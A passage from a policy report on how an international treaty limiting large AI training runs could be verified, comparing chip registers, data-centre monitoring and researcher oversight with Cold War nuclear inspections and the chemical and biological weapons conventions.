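The largest sites need monitoring that is continuous or built into the hardware, because occasional visits cannot police them. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could start a forbidden training run when the inspectors left in the evening and finish it before they returned in the morning. A challenge inspection would also come too late, because the host has 24 hours to grant access, which is enough time for three such runs.

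Breaking the limit would not by itself give a country superintelligence, and nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. If it took a run a hundred times larger than the limit, the same data centre would need 29 days. A run a thousand times larger would take almost ten months. Continuous monitoring could detect either run in its first hours, leaving weeks or months to respond, while monthly visits might not detect the 29-day run until it had finished.

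A government might also expel the inspectors and train AI openly. Monitoring would give the other side warning but would not lengthen the breakout time. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would lengthen it, perhaps to a decade or more, because the government would first have to rebuild the industry. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI systems. Their draft instead lets the Council cap annual chip production, to stop a country from stockpiling chips before it withdraws.

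### Following chips from the factory

A few companies dominate the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and Taiwan's TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for making the advanced processors inside them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. Under the draft, monitors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

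Inspectors could detect missing new chips by comparing factory output with the registers. They would have more trouble accounting for chips sold before monitoring began, and they would not learn how anyone used the chips. China's growing domestic chip industry would need its own monitors. The records would show how many chips each buyer purchases, which is commercially sensitive but reveals little about a company's models.

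Sales records and export licences already provide some of this information. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes further checks that the United States could introduce in about a year, covering where a chip is, who uses it and for what. Avellar and Grunewald designed these checks for export controls but think they could also help monitor an international agreement. There is no international inspectorate for chip factories.

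TSMC is based in Taiwan, and Beijing, which claims the island, would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Watching from outside

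Satellites, heat sensors and electricity records can reveal a large data centre without anyone entering it. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 need up to 70 megawatts before cooling, while 16 need about as much as a home car charger. States already have these tools, known as national technical means, and their use reveals little about the host that rivals can't already see. The draft would forbid governments from interfering with them or hiding sites from them.

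Outside observation misses small sites and cannot show what a large one is computing. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites of about 10,000 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses the same figure but warns that it rests on a single analysis. That analysis suggests that detection is possible at this scale, but it does not establish the smallest detectable site. Researchers have also done too little work on sites that their owners actively hide. For instance, a government could put its chips inside an aluminium smelter, whose ordinary power use would mask theirs.

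### Inspectors in the building

Inspectors on site can count chips, compare them with the register and confirm that idle machines are switched off. The draft's options for continuous monitoring include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and meters for power, heat and network traffic. The IAEA already monitors nuclear facilities in a similar way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, but no equivalent agency exists for AI.

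Challenge inspections would be for places where a government suspects undeclared activity. While the inspectors wait for access, officials from another country could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. The country under suspicion and the country that requested the inspection would both have to approve the inspectors. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

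Inspectors cannot tell what a rack of servers is computing by looking at it, so they also need to examine software, which is the most sensitive part of their work. Training code contains a company's methods, and the data may include medical or banking records. The draft forbids inspectors to take data from a training facility, but it requires the technical body to give everything it collects to Washington and Beijing, unfiltered. A Chinese company that submitted its code for approval could therefore reveal its methods to the American government.

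The agency in the sister text shares information about declared runs only if it finds a violation. Companies would keep more of their secrets, but each government would have to trust the agency's verdict. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security. Managed access, which inspectors already use in chemical plants, could reduce the trade-off.

### Checking what the chips compute

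Inspectors could learn something about how chips are used without reading any code. One simple way is to require that the cables between chips be too slow for training, since with 2025 methods chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one. A new training method that needed less communication would defeat this restriction.

In a fuller check, the operator declares every job the data centre runs. Devices on the network record a short code, or "fingerprint", of the data passing between machines, which changes if the data change. Inspectors then choose some jobs at random, rerun them and compare the results with the fingerprints. If the operator has falsified a share f of the records and inspectors recheck n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When 1 percent of the records are false, 300 checks give a 95 percent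 chance.

This works only if the devices record everything, because data sent over a hidden cable that bypassed them could not be rechecked. Both sides also have to trust the equipment. Some chips contain a sealed area that can certify which program ran there, but Beijing and Washington may each distrust certificates from the other country's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes logging network traffic instead. Other researchers suggest sensors that monitor a chip's memory traffic, or tamper-proof enclosures around the chips.

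Such methods could expose much less than letting an inspector read code. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The non-profit OpenMined has piloted a related method with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The method uses confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of a chip. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that the approach could work at scale today. In the pilot, however, a company was cooperating with a friendly government. A state that wanted to cheat would have private access to the hardware and could spend months attacking it.

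Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 estimate, expect that developing chips that can resist a capable state will take two to five years. They think that adding security devices to existing chips could take one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, the draft requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, likewise expects in the blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. Better tools would make an agreement less disruptive by letting more data centres stay open.

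*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report with contributors from Oxford, Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere, is more optimistic. It concludes that many possible agreements could be verified without speculative advances, though some would first need major investment. The two assessments are compatible, because a ban on nearly all large training runs is harder to verify than most other agreements.

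Manufacturers could also build the limit into the chips. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that factories stop making chips that can train new models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing ones. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus article by two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, describes a pause of perhaps ten years. Inspectors could then concentrate on a few factories, but the large existing stock of training-capable chips would still need monitoring. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

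### Restricting research and questioning researchers

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms could make up for a limit on compute. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training spread across many small sites, and the design of better AI chips. A division of the technical body would classify such work as "controlled", which governments must monitor, or "banned", which they must prevent. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

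Verifying limits on research depends on people, because sensors cannot detect ideas. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people are involved. They estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences.

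These methods might reveal a large secret project, because the other side would already know of many of the experts the project needed. The same methods could easily miss a few people working on ordinary computers. The interviews would expose what researchers know, including secrets unrelated to the treaty. The draft lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but few people will report their government's cheating in front of its officials.

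Whistleblowers could speak without that supervision. The draft offers them anonymous channels and asylum, and cancels any contract that forbids them to report violations. They could reveal plans and orders that no camera would record. Insiders can already leak information, but they lack this international protection. Even under the treaty, an engineer in a secret military programme would risk prison. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also recommends protecting whistleblowers, and warns that developers' reports about themselves cannot replace outside oversight.

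Combining methods improves the odds of detecting a secret project. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends using whistleblowers and audits alongside technical tools such as network taps and power monitors. If three independent methods each had an even chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 percent. In practice the methods are not fully independent, because a government careful enough to hide a site from satellites would probably also vet everyone who worked there.

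### A joint American, Chinese and British paper

Much of the technical work does not address how the United States and China would deal with each other. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, does not cover how they would check each other's domestic enforcement. It adds that legal, commercial or sovereignty objections may block verification before technical limits do.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) draws on past cooperation between countries and discusses how governments can turn their goals for AI into "concrete, checkable claims". Its twelve authors come from the United States, China and Britain, and the Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November. Xi's call in Shenzhen to keep AI under human control, for instance, would have to become a specific claim, such as that a certain data centre ran no training job above 10²⁴ FLOP in March, before an inspector had anything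 definite to examine.

They discuss three complementary ways to check such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. In the MIRI draft, resident inspectors and auditors would most naturally count as oversight, and cryptographic records as proof. Monitoring built into chips or networks would belong to infrastructure.

Shih and colleagues do not present these mechanisms as ready for a treaty. Some are more mature than others, and finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. They emphasise research and development on verification that both sides can trust as the next step. They want to support dialogue now, in case more capable AI later requires more ambitious measures.

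Developing monitoring devices jointly makes sense because a country that has helped design and test one has less reason to fear a hidden back door. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) also finds verification research well suited to cooperation between rivals. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification.

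Research on verification could also help evaders, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges. For example, engineers who build a detector together will all learn what it misses.

### Where verification is weakest

Better algorithms weaken any limit stated in FLOP. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that would take 16 chips five years to train today would take them about 20 months after one year of such progress, and about ten weeks after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. The research ban is supposed to prevent such advances, but it is the hardest part of the draft to verify.

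Mid-sized hidden clusters are the most dangerous. A thousand H100s could reach the limit in a month, and it is unclear whether intelligence services would find them. Sixty-three separate sites with 16 chips each would have about the same computing power, and none would have to appear on the register. Linking them for a single run would break the treaty. It would also be inefficient over slow connections, but research on training across scattered sites could change that, so the draft restricts that research.

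Military and intelligence data centres may exceed 16 H100s for reasons unrelated to advanced AI. The draft allows more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues concede that other countries might consider this unfair. A government that planned to cheat would also have good reason to do so at these sites, because inspectors would see the least there. Equipment that reported only whether a site complied would help, but it would have to withstand attacks by the host's intelligence service.

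The draft's focus on training is also becoming outdated. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it less urgent to monitor how people used existing models, because those models could not obviously do much to advance AI research. The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. If finished models can do that research, a data centre could break the research ban without training anything. Inspectors would then need to know what users ask the models to do, and Scher and colleagues accept that such controls would be more invasive.

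### Responding to a violation

Under the draft, other members would presume that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so they would not have to prove intent. They would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If these fail, they could disrupt the project by other means. The sister text includes a procedure for settling disputes, intended to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions".

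Washington and Beijing could act together against a small country, but the Council would be little help if one of them accused the other, because it acts only by consensus and the accused would have a vote. Enforcement would then depend on what the other power was willing to do alone and whether it could act before the breakout time ran out.

Gathering the chips in declared facilities would make them easier to disable, because there would be fewer sites and the other side would know where they were. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a credible threat to disable the chips helps deter cheating. But a government that fills in the register to prove its compliance could also be giving its rival a list of targets.

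## How the United States and the Soviet Union came to accept inspectors

Soviet leaders also worried that inspectors would collect useful information for a rival, and for decades they kept American inspectors out of their nuclear sites. In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to let Americans measure its missiles and live beside one of its missile factories. Over most of the next three decades, each country's inspectors visited the other's nuclear bases. The visits stopped in March 2020 and have not resumed.

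### Three inspections or seven

The argument over inspectors began with nuclear tests. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on banning them all, after scientists from both sides of the Cold War had studied how to detect violations. According to the National Security Archive (2003), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

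The difficulty was small underground tests, which the seismographs of the time could not always distinguish from earthquakes. Goodby, who worked on the talks for the American government, recalls another worry in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, that a small explosion in a large cavern might not register at all. The United States concluded that inspectors had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. For much of the negotiation, the Soviet Union replied that each country's own instruments were enough.

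In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the American negotiator Dean (1963) described how Washington had decided how many inspections to demand. It wanted one for every five tremors that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such tremors a year on their territory, which would mean 12 inspections a year. American scientists thought there were many more, so Washington wanted up to 20. Research then showed that there were fewer unidentified tremors than the Americans had feared, and Washington reduced its demand to between eight and ten, then to seven in February 1963.

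The Soviet Union changed its position on inspections more than once. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections, but it withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in spies. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered to allow two or three.

Seven inspections would have deterred a long series of secret tests much better than three, but neither number would have made a single test very risky. As a rough calculation, suppose that instruments could not identify 60 tremors in a year, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have had a 5 percent chance of finding the test, and seven about 12 percent. If ten of the 60 were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 43 percent with three inspections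 and 74 percent with seven. Real inspectors would have done better than chance by starting with the most suspicious tremors.

Dean had a different objection to a quota of two or three inspections a year. He argued that a government would hesitate to use its last ones because it would never want to be left with none for the rest of the year, so in practice it would have only one.

In *Proving the Negative*, an essay comparing nuclear and AI verification, Daley (2026) argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The records support him, since Kennedy had authorised his negotiators to settle for five, a number no seismologist had calculated. But Goodby thinks the Senate would never have approved two or three when the government had recently asked for 20. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, wanted to keep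 testing anyway.

Khrushchev had domestic critics too. According to Goodby, he had risked his standing with the Soviet military and party leadership to make the offer, and he was deeply offended when Washington asked for more inspections. He believed Dean had privately told a Soviet diplomat that Washington would accept three, but Dean denied saying this.

The two governments could not agree on what to discuss first. Moscow wanted to fix the number of inspections and leave the details for later. Washington wanted to know how the inspections would work before it settled on a number, since more thorough inspections could make up for having fewer. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called this an impasse in a joint letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963). They mentioned a proposal from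 neutral countries for a quota covering several years, which a government could use more flexibly than an annual one.

### What Khrushchev wanted to hide

By July 1963 Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer to allow inspections. *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, American envoy Harriman's report of their meeting, records that Khrushchev would not accept "even one single inspection". When Harriman assured him that Washington had no plans to spy, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone.

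Khrushchev worried that inspectors would learn about more than nuclear tests. In his memoirs, which the National Security Archive quotes, he wrote that they would have discovered that the Soviet Union was in "a relatively weak position". An inspector travelling to the site of an earthquake would have seen roads, bases and factories along the way, and Khrushchev could not have stopped Washington from using that knowledge. He also had some reason to doubt American motives, because President Dwight Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society to outside observers.

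### A ban that needed no visits

At the same meeting, Khrushchev accepted a smaller treaty that would ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the parties agreed to monitor those three environments with the systems they already had, so no party needed access to another's territory.

The American and British governments had offered a similar text in August 1962 as an alternative to a full ban, and Moscow had immediately rejected both proposals. When Khrushchev changed his mind, the negotiators had a draft to work from, and they finished in ten days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty entered into force on 10 October 1963.

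The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 greatly reduced radioactive fallout from the superpowers' tests but did little to slow the arms race, because both countries moved their testing underground. An AI treaty that likewise restricted only what can be detected from a distance might limit the number of very large data centres, which satellites can see, and ignore what their chips compute. Governments could agree to it without inspectors, but companies could keep building more capable models in the data centres they were allowed.

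The next nuclear agreements, which limited long-range missiles and missile defences in the 1970s, also kept inspectors out. Each country checked the other's compliance using satellites and other national technical means. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the joint commissions they set up to discuss suspected violations. The two countries later added exchanges of data and on-site inspections.

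### Why Moscow said yes

The change came in talks on intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Soviet territory from Western Europe within minutes. When President Ronald Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet Union agreed in principle to intrusive inspection, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security. In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place". The National Security Archive (2019) reports that the Soviet Union accepted, to the Americans' surprise. In April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more access than the United States was prepared for.

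Soviet records explain part of Gorbachev's reasoning. In February his adviser Alexander Yakovlev had told him that only major new initiatives could produce an agreement before Reagan left office, and that the necessary concessions would not harm Soviet security. The Soviet military supported the treaty because it would remove the American missiles it feared most, although many officers objected to giving up shorter-range ones. The United States had offered Khrushchev far less in 1963, because the test ban would have left every American missile in place.

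The military balance had also changed. By the 1980s the Soviet Union had roughly matched the United States in long-range nuclear weapons, and American satellites regularly photographed its bases. Inspectors would therefore find less weakness to report than in 1963, which probably made inspections easier for Moscow to accept. But both conditions already existed in the 1970s, when Moscow still refused, so they cannot explain the timing. The change of leader is a better explanation.

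### Washington's second thoughts

Once Moscow had accepted the principle of inspections, some American officials began to worry about Soviet inspectors in the United States. In August 1987 Washington reduced its verification demands, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger feared that Moscow would use inspections to acquire American technology unrelated to the treaty. European governments that had agreed to host American missiles had questions about Soviet visits to their territory.

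The State Department denied that it had softened its position. Gorbachev had just agreed to eliminate all these missiles instead of letting each country keep 100 warheads, and a total ban is easier to check because a single missile proves a violation. That was a good reason to ask for fewer inspections, but other officials told the newspaper that the revision also removed provisions Moscow could have used for spying. Washington had demanded intrusive inspections for years without thinking much about hosting them, since Moscow had always refused.

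### What the inspectors did

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Both countries finished in May 1991.

Inspectors first checked the lists of missiles and sites that each country had declared. In 60 days, American teams carried out 114 inspections and Soviet teams carried out 31, according to an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. Other visits confirmed that missiles had been destroyed and that bases had closed, and each country could inspect listed sites at short notice. An encyclopedia entry, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2018), reports more than 230 inspections in the first year.

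Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how the Americans went to Votkinsk, in the Urals region, and the Soviets to Magna, Utah. Washington had dropped a broader plan for factory monitors in August 1987, saying the factories would have to close anyway. Votkinsk stayed open because it also made the SS-25, a long-range missile the treaty allowed. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that the Soviets could have hidden a banned SS-20 inside the slightly larger SS-25. The monitors therefore checked vehicles leaving the gate and did not need to watch the work inside.

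The final treaty did not allow inspections at any time and place. An American inspection official said at a meeting recorded by the National Academies that he could inspect only the 133 places and activities on an agreed list, and only for the missiles the treaty covered. Each government relied on satellites and spies to find secret bases elsewhere. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a sceptical 1988 article in the Los Angeles Times, pointed out that the evidence for a short-notice inspection would also come from these sources, and doubted that the visit would add much.

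### START I and New START

Inspectors gained access to the two countries' most important weapons in the 1990s. START I, signed in 1991, limited long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. Each year it allowed 15 inspections to check declared data, ten to check how many warheads missiles carried and three at sites that a country said it no longer used. Further visits covered new facilities, suspect sites and the destruction of weapons, and the American monitors stayed at Votkinsk.

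New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. Ten were for bases with deployed weapons and eight for other sites, such as storage depots and test ranges. Washington and Moscow also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved missiles.

| Treaty | Routine visits allowed | What inspectors could not examine |
|---|---|---|
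| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | None | Any site |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 20 a year at short notice at first, plus monitors at one factory in each country | Sites outside the agreed list |
| START I, 1991 | 28 a year, plus monitors at Votkinsk | Warhead designs and warheads in storage |
| New START, 2010 | 18 a year | Warhead designs and warheads in storage |

Counting warheads required managed access. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and the host opened its nose section. Covers over the warheads let the inspectors count them without seeing their design. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. The treaty did not limit spare warheads in storage, so the inspectors had no right to count them.

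In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds no known major failure in the INF, START and New START inspection systems. The few known serious attempts to violate the treaties were all detected, though undiscovered violations would not appear in that record. He adds that most inspections involved only simple measurements.

### How the inspections ended

The INF Treaty had no expiry date, but its inspection rights ended in 2001, after 13 years. When the United States began raising concerns about a new Russian missile, the 9M729, in 2013, it no longer had the right to send inspectors. It said the missile exceeded the permitted range. Russia denied this and said in turn that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could hold banned cruise missiles.

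The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies It Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It* suggested that each country show the other the disputed equipment. Russian experts could open some of the American launchers, which would have shown what was in them that day, though not what the Americans could load later. The United States suspended the treaty in February 2019 and left it that August, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*.

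New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. The two countries then stopped exchanging data, though both said they would keep to the treaty's limits. Inspectors had not caught either side cheating. The system broke down because of the conflict over Ukraine, and better inspections would not have prevented that.

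The last binding transparency rules for American and Russian long-range nuclear forces ended when New START expired on 5 February 2026, according to *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026). No replacement is in force. Trump has called for talks with Russia and China, but China has never accepted a binding limit on its nuclear forces.

Suspicion has grown in the meantime. Schneider (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, warns that Russia may have used the years without inspections to add warheads to its missiles and could have thousands more than most Western estimates. This is hard to confirm or refute because satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile.

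### Which conditions hold for AI

Inspectors can count chips, as they could count missiles, but a count of chips only partly measures the danger. A missile's range stays the same until somebody rebuilds it, while better software can make the same chips far more useful. Rakotoarimanga points out that a software update can change a military system without visibly changing the hardware. Some AI models also become more capable when they spend more time computing an answer, which requires no new training run. Daley therefore treats training compute as a warning sign, not as a measure of what a country's AI can do.

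States also controlled the missile industry. Even the privately owned American factory at Magna made missile parts for the government. AI companies, by contrast, serve millions of private customers, and their data centres run other people's work alongside their own. Daley notes that AI laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers would each have different secrets to protect and different reasons to resist an agreement. Their governments could compel them to cooperate, but only with new laws or contracts.

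Rough parity is harder to find in AI, where the United States is ahead and wants to stay there. In the Cold War, parity meant that each country could still destroy the other. It did not require equal numbers of every weapon, and the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF Treaty. Khrushchev refused inspectors partly to hide how far behind he was, and Beijing could have the same motive. Washington would worry that Chinese inspectors would learn how American companies stay ahead.

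Whether an AI agreement could meet the last condition, that both sides could survive some cheating, depends on what AI turns out to do. A few hidden SS-20s would not have let Moscow disarm the United States, which had thousands of other warheads, many of them on submarines. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued similarly in 1963 that the risk was greater without a test ban treaty than with one. An AI agreement could tolerate some cheating, as the missile treaties did, if rivals could catch up within months, but one successful violation could be fatal if superintelligence gave its first owner lasting control over everyone else.

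In Daley's own example of the second case, the United States and China would declare training runs above a compute threshold in advance and let a joint body monitor them, but both could go on developing AI. This resembles New START's notifications more than its limits. It would reduce the risk of a surprise and require much less of each government than the ban Scher and colleagues propose. Even so, a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

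### Whether better monitoring makes agreement easier

Daley also warns that solving one verification problem for AI can worsen another. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less information. The other side is then less sure of compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement cite this doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying. In the test ban talks, opponents used the possibility of hiding an explosion in a cavern to demand stricter checks. A cavern could help hide an explosion, but they assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining risk as a reason to reject the treaty.

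AI could speed up this cycle, because software that finds violations in a data centre's records can also find secrets in them. The timing of a laboratory's training runs might reveal how often it experiments, and chip failures might reveal how reliable its hardware is. A government would also have to consider what a rival could learn from the same records years later with better AI.

Daley proposes building systems that separate evidence of compliance from all other information and let the inspected country check what the systems collected and kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. He also wants independent experts to test ways of cheating before an agreement, so that opponents cannot present every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw.

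Baker is more optimistic. He compares the likely obstacles to AI verification with their nuclear equivalents and concludes that, with enough preparation, each would become no harder than one governments have already overcome. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. But Baker examines the obstacles largely one at a time, while Daley argues that they interact. The cycle could be broken for missiles because inspectors could count the warheads while a cloth or metal cover protected the secret.

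Baker also argues that the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The two countries inspected intermediate-range missiles before the long-range missiles that mattered more to their security. For AI, this would favour starting with a limited system, such as a chip register or a few monitored data centres, and giving it the legal authority to expand.

That approach takes time. Twenty-four years passed between the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the INF Treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to monitor a full test ban before governments adopted its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is still not in force. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for such a slow process and recommends short rounds of joint testing, which scientists could begin unofficially before their governments agree on any limits.

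## Inspecting private industry under the biological and chemical weapons treaties

Missile inspectors dealt mainly with governments, but AI inspectors would have to enter private companies and judge whether ordinary-looking work broke the rules. Two weapons treaties already raise the same problem, because companies that make vaccines, pesticides and plastics use much of the equipment a weapons programme would need. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, has no inspectors, while under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit about 200 industrial sites a year.

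### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins as weapons but allows peaceful work with them, so a laboratory's compliance can depend on what its staff intend. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The United States did not insist on inspectors. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and his advisers saw little military value in such weapons.

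The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that also made ordinary medicines. It employed tens of thousands of people, and its scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak but could not prove it, and some American scientists found the meat story plausible. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Scientists later mapped the Sverdlovsk victims' locations and found that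 most had been in a narrow band downwind of the military site.

Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's facilities. Russian experts toured plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer, but Russia kept its main military laboratories closed, and the visits soon ended.

### Why Washington rejected a protocol in 2001

From 1995, diplomats in Geneva negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, routine visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them the United States would not accept it. He argued that the protocol would do little to catch or deter cheats and would put business and national security secrets at risk.

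The worry about detection is that germs grow fast. In ideal conditions, one milligram of bacteria that doubles every half hour becomes a kilogram in ten hours. A plant could grow a dangerous quantity in days and sterilise its tanks before a visit. A vaccine factory would also have legitimate reasons to keep fermentation tanks, and perhaps the germ itself, so an inspection that found no violation would prove little. An ambiguous finding could still ruin an honest company's reputation.

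Drug companies also feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets. Much of a biological product's value can lie in the strain and the growing conditions, which a trained visitor might partly work out from the equipment. The American government wanted to protect its own research on defending against biological weapons.

Supporters of the protocol replied that visits could make cheating harder without proving compliance. The Soviet case partly supports this. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, their hosts had prepared cover stories, but the visitors still left convinced that Moscow had a weapons programme. However, Pasechnik had already told them what to look for. Governments have still not agreed on a protocol.

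### Why chemical companies let inspectors in

Chemical weapons are easier to monitor than biological weapons because an army needs tonnes of them, made from particular ingredients. Negotiators could therefore list the chemicals to be controlled. Industry representatives helped design the rules, and governments held trial inspections at working plants before they finished the treaty. The treaty also restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay outside it, so American manufacturers stood to lose sales if the Senate refused to ratify. They lobbied for the treaty, while drug companies opposed the biological protocol.

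The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, employs the inspectors. They carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Type of site | Example | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: chemicals with almost no peaceful use | Sarin, made in small amounts for research on protection | 11 |
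| Schedule 2: chemicals with some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | 49 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | 10 |
| Other plants that make organic chemicals | A plant making more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted chemicals | 130 |

The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241, its pre-pandemic target, for 2027. Several thousand plants are open to inspection, most of them in the last group. If that group had 4,000 plants, 130 visits a year would reach each one about once every 31 years.

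### One visit, step by step

Suppose a German company makes 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for ink. Each year it reports its production to a national authority, which passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. In Britain, the national authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

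When the OPCW selects the plant, it must give at least 48 hours' notice. The visit begins with a briefing of up to three hours on the layout, the work and the safety rules. The inspectors then follow the thiodiglycol from the raw materials through the reactors to storage, and compare production and sales records with the declaration. They look for missing thiodiglycol and for equipment that could turn it into mustard gas.

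Under managed access, the company might cover a control panel, or show the inspectors how much of an ingredient it used without revealing the full recipe. If the inspectors take a sample, they can run their instrument in a "blinded" mode, which checks the sample against a library of relevant chemicals and identifies nothing else, so the company's other products stay secret.

The inspectors must leave within 96 hours. They give the company and the government their preliminary findings in writing within a day, and the government can comment before the OPCW completes its confidential report.

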